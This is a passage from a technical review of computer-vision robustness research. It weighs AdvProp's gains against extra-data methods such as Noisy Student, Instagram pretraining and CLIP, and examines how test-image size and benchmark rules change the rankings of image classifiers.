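The case that the gains do not carry over holds up well for new photographs similar to ImageNet's, even for methods that Taori and colleagues could not have tested. The table shows AdvProp, pyramid and discrete-training results from the two 2022 studies by Herrmann and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues. It compares each with a normally trained network of nearly equal ImageNet accuracy from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. T2T-14 is a small vision transformer.

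| Network trained on adversarial images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Normal network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, AdvProp (Mao) | 77.6 | 65.5 | ResNet-101 | 77.3 | 65.7 |
| ResNet-50, AdvProp (Herrmann) | 77.4 | 65.6 | DenseNet-161 | 77.4 | 65.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pyramid attack | 81.7 | 70.8 | T2T-14 | 81.6 | 70.9 |
| ViT-B/16, discrete training | 81.5 | 70.8 | T2T-14 | 81.6 | 70.9 |

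The two networks in each row are within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNetV2. Training with the pyramid attack raised ViT-B/16 by 3.3 points on this set, but the baseline had been unusually weak there for its ImageNet accuracy, and the gain brought it up to the level of other networks. These comparisons are rough because they mix results from different teams, but they make a large effect unlikely.

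ObjectNet is harder to judge in this way because teams score it differently. Herrmann and colleagues report 26.5% for a normal ResNet-50, while Liu and colleagues report 17.9%. In Herrmann and colleagues' tests, training with the pyramid attack raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 3.6 points on ObjectNet and 1.8 on ImageNet, so a modest benefit beyond the gain in ordinary accuracy is possible. However, CLIP lost about 15 points on ObjectNet after brief adversarial fine-tuning, although the narrow fine-tuning dataset may partly explain the loss.

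*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of adversarially trained networks under shift. It tested 706 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but mainly to find out whether they still resist attacks when the images come from a new source. On average, the ImageNet networks' accuracy under attack was 27 points lower on shifted images than on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that a network able to withstand every attack on ordinary ImageNet images would withstand only 43% on shifted ones. Such a long extrapolation is speculative, but the slopes behind it are informative. For fog, ten extra points of accuracy under attack on ordinary images come with about one extra point on foggy images.

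Li and colleagues also measured accuracy without an attack. For most shifts, the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on shifted images again rose roughly in a straight line with their accuracy on ordinary images, which explained more than 90% of the variation. The exceptions included ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast. The networks that strayed from the line were mostly the strongest ones, so a trend fitted to many weaker networks may not predict how the strongest perform.

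## The case that training data matters more, and whether to exclude it

A third position is that the training images matter more than the training method. AdvProp's gains on shifted test sets may be real, but training on more photographs, or more varied ones, may bring larger gains. This position also raises the question of whether it was fair for Xie and colleagues to exclude models trained on extra data when they claimed the best results.

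### More images, longer training and larger networks

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect of data directly. They trained networks on subsets of ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. The subsets ranged from 1.28 million images, the size of standard ImageNet, to 13 million. They combined five subset sizes with five training lengths, from about 113,000 steps to 1.1 million. They used two networks, a ResNet-50 and a deeper network three times as wide. After fine-tuning each network on standard ImageNet, they tested it on the shifted sets.

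Going from the smallest subset and shortest training to the largest subset and longest training cut the larger network's errors by 20% to 30% on most shifted sets. The gain was smallest on the YouTube video frames. Training for 1.1 million steps gave lower accuracy than training for 457,000 unless the network had all 13 million images. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the larger network cut errors by 5% to 20%.

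AdvProp removed about 11% of EfficientNet-B7's errors on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, so scaling up removed roughly two to three times as large a share. Scaling up also used ten times as many images and training steps. AdvProp needs no new images but takes about seven times as many passes through the network as vanilla training. The networks differ too, so this is only a rough comparison.

Djolonga and colleagues did not include adversarial training in the scaling experiment, so the experiment can't show whether AdvProp's gains would persist with a larger training set. The pyramid attack's gains did persist after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, so adversarial training can still help when a model has more training data.

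To find out what models learn from extra data, Djolonga and colleagues cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 backgrounds, varying each object's size, position and angle. With more training data, accuracy varied less with all three. Across sizes, accuracy improved most for small objects that cover 10% to 20% of the picture. AdvProp's perturbations don't change an object's size, position or angle, so it is not obvious how training with them could have the same effect.

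In the same paper, Djolonga and colleagues compare 39 existing models, including AdvProp versions of some of the smaller EfficientNets, on 23 measures of robustness and 19 new tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Average robustness correlated with success on the new tasks at 0.73, but ImageNet accuracy predicted that success just as well. When they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score, the correlation fell to 0.12. This is some evidence against the claim about richer representations, since more general features should help on new tasks. However, the correlation pools many kinds of model, so it is weak evidence about AdvProp in particular.

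### Noisy Student

The largest gains on AdvProp's test sets came from a method that uses unlabelled photographs. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, describe it as follows. (The first author is Qizhe Xie, not AdvProp's Cihang Xie, but Quoc Le worked on both papers.)

1. Train a "teacher" network on labelled ImageNet images.
2. Use the teacher to assign labels to a large set of unlabelled photographs.
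3. Train a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets of images. Add noise during this training: random edits to the images, Dropout and stochastic depth.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The teacher labels clean images, and the student learns to predict the same labels from edited versions. This training uses far more photographs than ImageNet contains, and it teaches the student that the edits do not change what an object is.

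The photographs came from JFT, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. Xie, Luong and colleagues ignored JFT's own labels and removed images that also appear in the ImageNet validation set. They used an EfficientNet-B0 to pick photographs that seemed to belong to ImageNet classes, up to 130,000 per class, and duplicated some images in classes that had too few. This gave them 130 million training images, 81 million of them unique.

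Their best network, EfficientNet-L2, has 480 million parameters and went through three rounds of this process. Its mCE on the 224-pixel release of ImageNet-C was 30.0, down from 47.5 with ordinary training. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7% on ImageNet-A and from 85.5% to 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet.

Some of this improvement comes from the added noise and repeated training the student receives, rather than from the extra photographs. In a simpler experiment, Xie, Luong and colleagues ran one round with teachers and students of equal size, and gave the baselines the same kind of random image edits. ImageNet accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for every network from B0 to B7. AdvProp adds nearly as much to B7 (0.7 points), but only 0.2 to 0.4 points to B0 through B4.

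### AdvProp against a network trained on Instagram

Xie and colleagues compared their EfficientNet-B8, trained with AdvProp on standard ImageNet, with a much larger network trained on extra data, from *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018). The larger network, a ResNeXt-101 with 829 million parameters, was trained first to predict the hashtags on Instagram photographs and then on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B8 scored 85.5%, and the ResNeXt-101 scored 85.4%.

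The AdvProp and Noisy Student papers both say that this network used 3.5 billion photographs. The largest collection in the study was that size, but the 85.4% result came from a set of 940 million. That is about 730 times ImageNet's 1.28 million images, not 3,000 times. Mahajan and colleagues chose the set's roughly 1,500 hashtags to match the names of ImageNet's classes.

The gap of 0.1 points is about 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so the two networks are effectively tied. Mahajan and colleagues also found 150 validation images among their Instagram photographs, which could change the score by up to 0.3 points.

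The tie doesn't hold on harder images. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested the Instagram networks on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. Xie and colleagues don't report B8 scores on those sets, so the table uses B7 for AdvProp's best results.

| Network | Extra images | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp | none | 66 million | 85.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 |
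| EfficientNet-B8, AdvProp | none | 88 million | 85.5 | – | – |
| ResNeXt-101, small | none | 88 million | 79.3 | 66.6 | 10.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, small, Instagram | about 1 billion | 88 million | 82.2 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, large, Instagram | 940 million | 829 million | 85.4 | 45.7 | 61.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | none | 480 million | 85.5 | 47.5 | 49.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 81 million | 480 million | 88.4 | 30.0 | 83.7 |

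The large Instagram network beats AdvProp's best by 7.2 points of mCE and 16.3 points on ImageNet-A.

Much of that lead comes from model size. The small Instagram network has as many parameters as B8, and it scores almost the same as B7 with AdvProp on the two harder sets. Its accuracy on ordinary images is three points lower, so the extra photographs seem to help more on hard images than on easy ones.

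The two small ResNeXt networks share an architecture, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence in the table. The one trained with Instagram photographs has an mCE 14.9 points lower and an ImageNet-A accuracy 35.2 points higher. The next table shows each approach's gains as the share of errors removed, using mCE for ImageNet-C.

| Change | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
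| AdvProp, on EfficientNet-B7 | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Instagram photographs, on the small ResNeXt-101 | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| Noisy Student, on EfficientNet-L2 | 20% | 37% | 68% |

The methods with extra data remove more errors than AdvProp on every test set. But AdvProp's effect is the most concentrated on ImageNet-C, where it removes about 2.4 times as large a share of errors as on ordinary ImageNet. The ratios for the two methods with extra data are 1.6 and 1.8. AdvProp may therefore help with distorted images in particular, while extra photographs improve recognition more broadly.

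Size also complicates AdvProp's claim to the best results without extra data. Plain EfficientNet-L2 uses neither adversarial images nor extra photographs, yet it beats B7 with AdvProp on both harder sets. (On ImageNet-C the two teams gave their networks images of different sizes, which can change the ranking, but this doesn't affect ImageNet-A.)

AdvProp also explains only part of B8's tie with the Instagram network. Mahajan and colleagues report that their ResNeXt scores 79.8% when trained on ImageNet alone, and the Instagram photographs added 5.6 points. B8 scores 84.8% without AdvProp, so EfficientNet's better design and training recipe account for five points over the ResNeXt's ImageNet-only score, and AdvProp added the last 0.7.

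Extra data did not make the networks rely on shape as much as people do. Orhan tested them on Geirhos and colleagues' pictures, in which shape and texture disagree. The small ResNeXt classified images by shape 25.9% of the time with ImageNet training and 39.1% with Instagram photographs. The largest Instagram network reached 42.8%, compared with 95.9% for people and 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A while relying mostly on texture.

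### Amount or variety

Instagram photographs are more numerous and more varied than ImageNet's. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate the possible causes of CLIP's success on shifted images. Ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy when tested on ImageNetV2 instead of ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about six. CLIP differs from those models in several ways: it trains on 400 million images, the images come from the web, it learns from captions, users give it class names as text, and it uses a different loss function.

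Earlier work had already made dataset size alone an unlikely explanation. Training networks on random subsets of one dataset changed their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network to match the images with their text and another to predict the usual class labels. Both followed the same trend on most shifted sets, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Changing the wording of the class names or using similar loss functions on ImageNet did not improve robustness either.

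Changing the training images did improve robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection, without using the captions. They fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than ImageNet-trained models of the same accuracy.

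So the source of the photographs matters more than their number, at least for effective robustness. These networks are far less accurate than the EfficientNets, though, and the experiments do not identify which property of the photographs is responsible. The results also imply that the 20% to 30% reduction in errors found by Djolonga and colleagues may partly reflect higher accuracy in general, since all the subsets in their scaling grid came from the same collection.

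On ImageNet-R, editing the training images reduced error far more than pretraining on ten times as many labelled images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K lowered its error on renditions only from 63.9% to 62.8%, while training it on images edited with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error to 53.2%. A larger network, ResNet-152, reached 58.7% without extra data.

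Pretraining on Instagram images can help on ImageNet-R, but Hendrycks and colleagues discount that result. People post drawings and paintings on Instagram, whereas ImageNet's annotators were told to leave them out. A network pretrained on Instagram may do better only because its training data included the kind of image in the test.

### Are the test sets still unfamiliar?

The same doubt applies to every model trained on web images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) searched LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images, for copies of test images. They found near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%.

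Near duplicates are an extreme case, so the team also removed images that were merely similar. They measured similarity using the internal features of an existing CLIP model, which reflect both content and style. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This left a web-scale training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

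The procedure removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. A similar procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Removing the closest images changed accuracy by less than one point on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Close matches help, but they explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

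But this experiment left many sketches in the training data. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats and horses. The model could still learn what sketches look like and combine that with what it learned about dogs from photographs.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. Under strict classifier settings, at least 7.9% of a deduplicated LAION set (about 16 million images) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet (about 5,000 images). Even after the 2023 study removed the close matches, its training set was still at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million images.

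Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images classified as natural. It did much worse on renditions than CLIP models trained on the usual mixture. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles. The two studies are compatible, since CLIP needs experience with the style of the test images but not close copies of them.

AdvProp's networks trained on a set with few renditions, so exposure to artwork is a much weaker explanation for their success on ImageNet-R than for CLIP's. Their improvement is smaller than those from web data, but it is better evidence that a network can cope with a style it has rarely seen.

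The finding about renditions does not directly apply to photographs such as those in ObjectNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered whether they could remove everything resembling ImageNet-A from the training data, but ImageNet-A's images share no clear style.

ImageNet-C has a similar problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose distortions that are common in real pictures. Hundreds of millions of web images will almost certainly include many examples of them, so a good score no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark of distortions intended to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. Its images and evaluation code are publicly available.

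### Whether to exclude extra data

The best reason to exclude extra training data is to isolate the effect of the training method. If two networks differ in both training images and training method, a difference in their scores can't be credited to either one. Excluding extra data also lets other researchers take part in the comparison. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers can't obtain their exact set of Instagram photographs, and JFT is private too. A third reason, from the work on renditions, is that training only on standard ImageNet keeps some of the test sets unfamiliar to the networks.

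On the other hand, someone choosing a classifier for blurred photographs wants the one that works best, regardless of how its makers achieved that. A ranking that excludes networks trained on extra data would omit those with the lowest error.

The rules of ImageNet-C also allow extra data. AdvProp cites an early version of the benchmark, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. Its rules permit training on ImageNet and on "whatever other training sets the investigator wishes to include", but forbid training on the test corruptions. In the later version, Hendrycks and Dietterich still allow extra data, but they only advise against training on the test corruptions and ask researchers to say if they have done so. Xie and colleagues followed the benchmark's rules when they left out models trained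 on the test distortions, but they added the condition that excluded extra data themselves.

"Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition" says openly that it excludes models trained on extra data, but it does so only on the harder test sets. On ordinary ImageNet, where B8 has a tiny lead over the Instagram network, it reports both scores. The Instagram network leads by a wide margin on the harder sets, but the paper omits its scores there. A reader could easily conclude that AdvProp makes up for a lack of data in general, when the evidence covers only ordinary ImageNet.

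The claim about richer representations does not depend on this choice, because it rests on comparisons between AdvProp and vanilla versions of the same network trained on the same photographs. The Instagram results show that AdvProp's gains are small compared with what other approaches achieve, but not that the gains are false. A fair report would compare methods trained on identical images, and would also compare complete systems with their extra data listed.

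Even "no extra data" is harder to define than it sounds, because extra images can enter through the tools that prepare the training set:

- **Image generators.** The VQGAN in Discrete Adversarial Training learned from OpenImages.
- **Style images.** Training on Stylized-ImageNet brings in textures from paintings, which ImageNet-R also contains.
- **Teachers.** After the first round of Noisy Student, the teacher has already learned from JFT. If it labelled ImageNet pictures for a new student, that student could benefit from JFT without seeing a single JFT image.

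DeepAugment shows that knowledge from other data does not always explain the result. Its image-to-image networks, which compress pictures or increase their resolution, could bring in such knowledge, but Hendrycks and colleagues report that the approach also works with untrained networks. DeepAugment also did slightly better than style transfer on ImageNet-R, with 57.8% error against 58.5%, so a gain on artwork does not require textures from real paintings.

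AdvProp passes even a strict version of the rule, because it needs no generator, style collection or teacher.

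## How the size of the test images changes the comparison

Besides excluding extra data, Xie and colleagues gave every network images of 224 by 224 pixels on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet. They chose that size because the distortions suit it and earlier researchers had used it. This rule doesn't cover ImageNet-A, so the networks presumably received those photographs at their usual sizes.

Giving every network the same images sounds neutral, but it handicaps some EfficientNets far more than others.

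### How far 224 pixels is from each network's usual size

A convolutional network can process images of almost any size. It applies the same filters at every position and then averages the results over the whole picture, so its final layer always receives the same number of values. But the filters learn from images at the network's native resolution, and Touvron and colleagues list very different native resolutions for the EfficientNets. (Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b7.aa_in1k* also gives 600 by 600 for B7.)

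| Network | Native width, pixels | 224 as share of native width | 224 × 224 as share of native pixels | Vanilla mCE at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 224 | 100% | 100% | 70.7 |
| B1 | 240 | 93% | 87% | 65.1 |
| B2 | 260 | 86% | 74% | 64.1 |
| B3 | 300 | 75% | 56% | 62.9 |
| B4 | 380 | 59% | 35% | 60.7 |
| B5 | 456 | 49% | 24% | 62.3 |
| B6 | 528 | 42% | 18% | 60.6 |
| B7 | 600 | 37% | 14% | 59.4 |

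Vanilla mCE improves by 10.0 points from B0 to B4 but by only 1.3 from B4 to B7, and B5 does worse than B4. Some slowdown is normal because the larger networks also gain less on ordinary ImageNet, but the mCE improvement per point of ImageNet accuracy also falls, from about 1.8 points between B0 and B4 to only 0.9 between B4 and B7. On ImageNet-A, where the rule does not apply, vanilla accuracy still rises by 11.3 points from B4 to B7.

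Stylized-ImageNet also follows the 224-pixel rule, but its slowdown is roughly in line with ordinary accuracy. The mismatch may matter less when the test images have already lost their fine texture.

### Why the wrong size lowers accuracy

Standard cropping already makes objects about 80% as large at test time as in training. For B7, which is trained on 600-pixel images, testing on 224-pixel images reduces this to about 30% (0.8 × 224/600). A goldfinch that typically spans 300 pixels in B7's training images would span about 90 in the test images.

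Touvron and colleagues' 2019 ResNet-50 lost 11.6 points of accuracy when tested on images shrunk to 57% of their usual width. Testing at 224 pixels is about the same reduction for B4 and a larger one for B5, B6 and B7.

Resizing an image also changes the means and variances of a network's internal features, so the values stored in its batch-norm layers no longer match. Wang, Sun and colleagues therefore trained each network to handle several image sizes, with shared convolutions but separate batch-norm layers for each size (*Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, 2020). AdvProp uses the same design for clean and adversarial images.

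When Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 224-pixel and 96-pixel images together, it was 1.6 points more accurate at 224 pixels than a network trained only at that size. At 96 pixels, it was 0.8 points less accurate than a network trained only at 96. They attribute both results to object size. Adding small images makes the average object in training smaller and so closer in size to the objects in the 224-pixel test, while adding large images moves the average further from the object size in the 96-pixel test.

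More pixels do not help with every picture. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate ResNet-18 for each image size. On 13.2% of all validation images, the 224-pixel network was right and the 96-pixel network was wrong. But on 5.2%, the 96-pixel network was right and the 192-pixel network was wrong. Some of these differences are ordinary disagreement between separately trained networks.

The vanilla and AdvProp versions of B7 have the same native resolution, so the mismatch between that resolution and the test image size can't alone explain AdvProp's gain. It could still inflate the gain if training on adversarial images makes a network more tolerant of small images.

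### Tuning the test size

Touvron and colleagues' remedy, FixRes, leaves the main training unchanged but then briefly retrains the last layers on images prepared the same way as the test images, usually at a larger size than in the main training. In a 2020 follow-up, Touvron and colleagues applied FixRes to EfficientNets that had already been trained with AdvProp. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for five of the nine networks.

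| Network | Test width, pixels | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 224 → 320 | 77.6 → 79.3 | 65.5 → 67.8 |
| B3 | 300 → 472 | 81.9 → 83.0 | 70.9 → 72.7 |
| B5 | 456 → 576 | 84.3 → 84.7 | 74.6 → 75.1 |
| B7 | 600 → 632 | 85.2 → 85.3 | 76.1 → 75.8 |
| B8 | 672 → 800 | 85.5 → 85.7 | 76.1 → 75.9 |

FixRes adds 1.7 points to B0's ImageNet accuracy, compared with 0.3 from AdvProp. For B7 it adds 0.1, about the usual variation between training runs, while AdvProp adds 0.7. A small EfficientNet's score therefore depends more on how researchers prepare the test images than on whether it trained on adversarial ones. Image size may not account for all of the FixRes gain, because Touvron and colleagues also used label smoothing, which softens the training labels, during the retraining. The larger images also need more computation, since a 320-pixel image has about twice as many pixels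 as a 224-pixel one.

The benefit does not extend to distorted images. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, FixRes raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.0% to 79.0% on ImageNet but lowered its average accuracy on corrupted images from 44.7% to 43.3%. For PNASNet, another convolutional network, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.0 point and corruption accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The large Instagram ResNeXt gained 0.8 points on ImageNet and nothing on corruptions.

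### Enlarging small images

In the Noisy Student study, Xie, Luong and colleagues instead used both the 224-pixel and the 299-pixel releases of ImageNet-C, and resized the images to the size on which their EfficientNets had trained. For EfficientNet-L2, which trained mainly at 475 pixels, this at least doubles the width of a 224-pixel image.

| Network | 224 release, accuracy | 224 release, mCE | 299 release, accuracy | 299 release, mCE |
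|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet only | 62.6% | 47.5 | 66.6% | 42.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 76.5% | 30.0 | 77.8% | 28.3 |

Enlarging an image restores the size of the objects but not the detail lost when the original photograph was shrunk. The 299-pixel release keeps more of that detail because each image has 1.8 times as many pixels. Its distortions may also be weaker relative to the picture.

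Whatever the mix of causes, switching releases improves the ImageNet-only L2's mCE by 5.0 points, about three quarters of AdvProp's 6.5-point gain on B7, without any change to the network. The Noisy Student version improves by only 1.7 points, so its advantage over the ImageNet-only version shrinks from 17.5 points to 14.2.

The choice of release can also decide which network looks better. The Instagram ResNeXt's mCE of 45.7 on the 224-pixel release is better than the ImageNet-only L2's 47.5 on that release, but worse than the L2's 42.5 on the release with larger images. The Noisy Student abstract compares scores from different releases when it reports an improvement from the ResNeXt's 45.7 to 28.3, or 17.4 points. On the 224-pixel release alone, the improvement is 15.7 points.

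L2's results don't show how much B7 would gain from enlarged images. L2 has about seven times as many parameters as B7, so its size may explain much of the gap between its mCE of 47.5 and vanilla B7's 59.4.

### A ranking that reverses

On published ImageNet-C scores, the Instagram ResNeXt beats B7 with AdvProp, with an mCE of 45.7 against 52.9 (lower is better). In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, B7 with AdvProp does better, averaging 68.9% accuracy on corrupted images against 65.5% for the ResNeXt.

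The testbed takes a plain average over 38 settings, while mCE takes a scaled average over 15 corruptions. Nineteen of the settings use the stored ImageNet-C files. The other 19 use ordinary validation photographs, which software distorts in memory just before they enter the network. Most corruption types appear in both forms, but glass blur is only in the stored set and greyscale only in the in-memory set. Nine of the 38 settings fall outside the standard 15 corruptions: greyscale, and both forms of speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

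Image size differs as well. The study's code, the *imagenet testbed*, resizes and crops images in a way specific to each model before applying the in-memory distortions, according to its documentation. The documentation lists the sizes for ResNet-50 but not for B7 or the Instagram ResNeXt. B7 with AdvProp scores 85.1% on clean images in the testbed, almost the same as the 85.2% that Xie and colleagues report. It could hardly score that high on 224-pixel images, so the testbed very probably runs B7 at or near 600 pixels.

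The published numbers allow a rough check on whether image size caused the reversal. For networks with both a published mCE and a published average error rate on ImageNet-C, the error rate is about 0.79 times the mCE. Vanilla B7, for example, has an mCE of 59.4 and an error rate of 46.9%. This ratio gives an estimate of every network's accuracy under the 224-pixel rule. Accuracy should shift by similar amounts for all the networks if the different list of corruptions explains the change, but by more for networks with a higher native resolution if image size explains it.

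In the table, the first number in each pair is the estimated accuracy at 224 pixels and the second is the testbed average, both in percent. The last two columns give AdvProp's gain in percentage points.

| Network | Vanilla | AdvProp | Gain at 224 pixels | Gain in the testbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 44.1 → 45.3 | 47.7 → 49.9 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| B1 | 48.6 → 51.2 | 52.4 → 53.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| B2 | 49.4 → 53.5 | 51.5 → 55.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
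| B3 | 50.3 → 55.5 | 54.3 → 60.6 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| B4 | 52.0 → 59.6 | 53.7 → 64.9 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| B5 | 50.8 → 62.3 | 55.6 → 67.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| B6 | 52.1 → 63.4 | 57.7 → 68.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| B7 | 53.1 → 62.8 | 58.2 → 68.9 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The shift grows with native resolution. Vanilla B0 scores 1.2 points higher in the testbed, B4 7.6 points higher, and B5, B6 and B7 about 10 to 12 points higher. ResNet-50 and the Instagram ResNeXt, which normally take 224-pixel images, score about 2.6 and 1.6 points higher. So the ranking reverses because B7 gains much more than the ResNeXt, and image size is the most likely reason. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies tested B7 at both image sizes on the same corruptions.

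The table also shows that AdvProp's advantage on distorted images doesn't depend on the 224-pixel rule, which gives large networks unusually small images. In the testbed, AdvProp still improves all eight networks, by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 3.8 under the rule.

The testbed ranking may not be the fairer one, because the same distortion can do less harm to a larger image. A blur nine pixels wide covers 4% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 1.5% of a 600-pixel one. Random noise also does less harm at the larger size, because the same part of an object covers about seven times as many pixels, and averaging over them reduces the noise by a factor of 2.7. Unless the software strengthens its distortions for larger images, the in-memory settings are easier for B7 than for the ResNeXt.

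Results for single corruptions also depend on whether the images come from stored files, so the name of a corruption is not enough to identify the test. Among models with some robustness method or extra data, effective robustness to Gaussian blur correlates at 0.40 with effective robustness on ObjectNet when the blurred images come from disk, and at −0.07 when software blurs them in memory. Taori and colleagues included both versions because JPEG compression in the stored files can affect accuracy, but image size may also differ between the versions.

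In the testbed, a B7 trained with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen ordinary edits to training images, averages 69.1% on the corruptions, slightly above AdvProp's 68.9%. But for B5, RandAugment reaches 63.4%, against 67.8% for AdvProp. The B7 result makes AutoAugment look like a rather weak baseline for that network, though one model is not enough to establish that ordinary edits work as well as adversarial images on large networks.

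### The best size depends on the test set

Djolonga and colleagues tested their models, including EfficientNets up to B5, at eight image sizes from 64 to 768 pixels. They compared each model's accuracy at its recommended size with its accuracy at the best of the eight sizes, with and without FixRes.

Networks often did best on ImageNet-C at the image size used in training, and FixRes rarely changed this. Djolonga and colleagues were not surprised, because the stored images are only 224 pixels wide and enlarging them adds no information. The result favours Noisy Student's approach over AdvProp's, because if a network does best at its training size, testing it at 224 pixels understates what it can do with the same files.

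The results were different for photographs. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, most models were considerably more accurate at the best image size than at the recommended one, and FixRes often added another substantial gain. On ImageNetV2, the benefit was usually slight. For the video frames, larger images helped small ResNets and EfficientNets but not the larger networks. These gains are somewhat overstated because Djolonga and colleagues chose the best size using the test images themselves, whereas someone working with a new kind of photograph would have to choose it in advance.

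Extra detail explains only part of why FixRes helps. On ObjectNet, retraining with central crops instead of random ones could raise accuracy even at the original image size, because central crops remove the difference in object size between training and testing. Any comparison on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A therefore needs caution, since a network can gain accuracy there from better-matched cropping without getting better at recognising unusual objects or scenes.

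The type of normalisation also affects how well a model handles objects of different sizes. On Djolonga and colleagues' pasted-object images, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation did better on large objects than one with group normalisation, but worse on small ones. They did not investigate why, but the result means that zooming in could reverse the ranking of two networks, even if they were trained on the same photographs.

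Enlarging a whole image makes an object cover more pixels but the same share of the image. Cropping the edges afterwards makes the object fill a larger share and removes some of its surroundings. The stored ImageNet-C images have already been cropped. The testbed's standard step for ResNet-50 resizes an image to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, so applying it to the stored images removes another 23% of their area and makes everything left 14% wider. This would make a small object in the centre easier to recognise and one near the edge harder.

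### What each rule keeps equal

No rule can make everything equal for networks with different native resolutions.

| Rule | Image detail available | Fit with training size | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every network at 224 pixels, as in AdvProp | Equal | Poor for large EfficientNets | Far below normal for large EfficientNets |
| Enlarge one release to native resolution, as in Noisy Student | Equal | Good for object size, but enlarged images look smoother | Normal for each network |
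| Distort photographs at each network's own size, as in the testbed's in-memory settings | Greater for networks with larger inputs | Good | Normal for each network |
| Search for each network's best size, as Djolonga and colleagues did | Equal on ImageNet-C, unequal on larger photographs | Whatever works best | Depends on the chosen size |

The 224-pixel rule tests B7 with about a seventh of its usual computation. Hugging Face lists 38.3 billion multiply-and-add operations for B7 on one 600-pixel image. The number of operations is nearly proportional to the number of pixels, so a 224-pixel image needs only about 5.3 billion. Testing at 224 pixels could be sensible for someone who needs fast answers, but a user who chose B7 for its accuracy and had only small pictures would enlarge them.

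The choice of rule matters little for AdvProp's main claim, since AdvProp beats vanilla training either way, but it matters much more for comparisons between different networks. The ImageNet-only L2 beats B7 with AdvProp on ImageNet-C, but only L2 was tested on enlarged images. Its lead is 4.4 points of accuracy, less than half the difference between B7's scores under the two procedures, so either network might score higher if both were tested the same way.

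A fairer comparison would use one release of ImageNet-C, enlarge its images to each network's native resolution and report the release's image size beside the score. Running the vanilla and AdvProp versions of B7 at both 224 and 600 pixels would also separate the effect of image size from that of the corruption list. The later studies by Herrmann and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, because ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 normally take 224-pixel images. This makes their ImageNet-C results easier to interpret than those for the large EfficientNets, even though the networks are less accurate.

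## Whether training distortions resemble the test distortions

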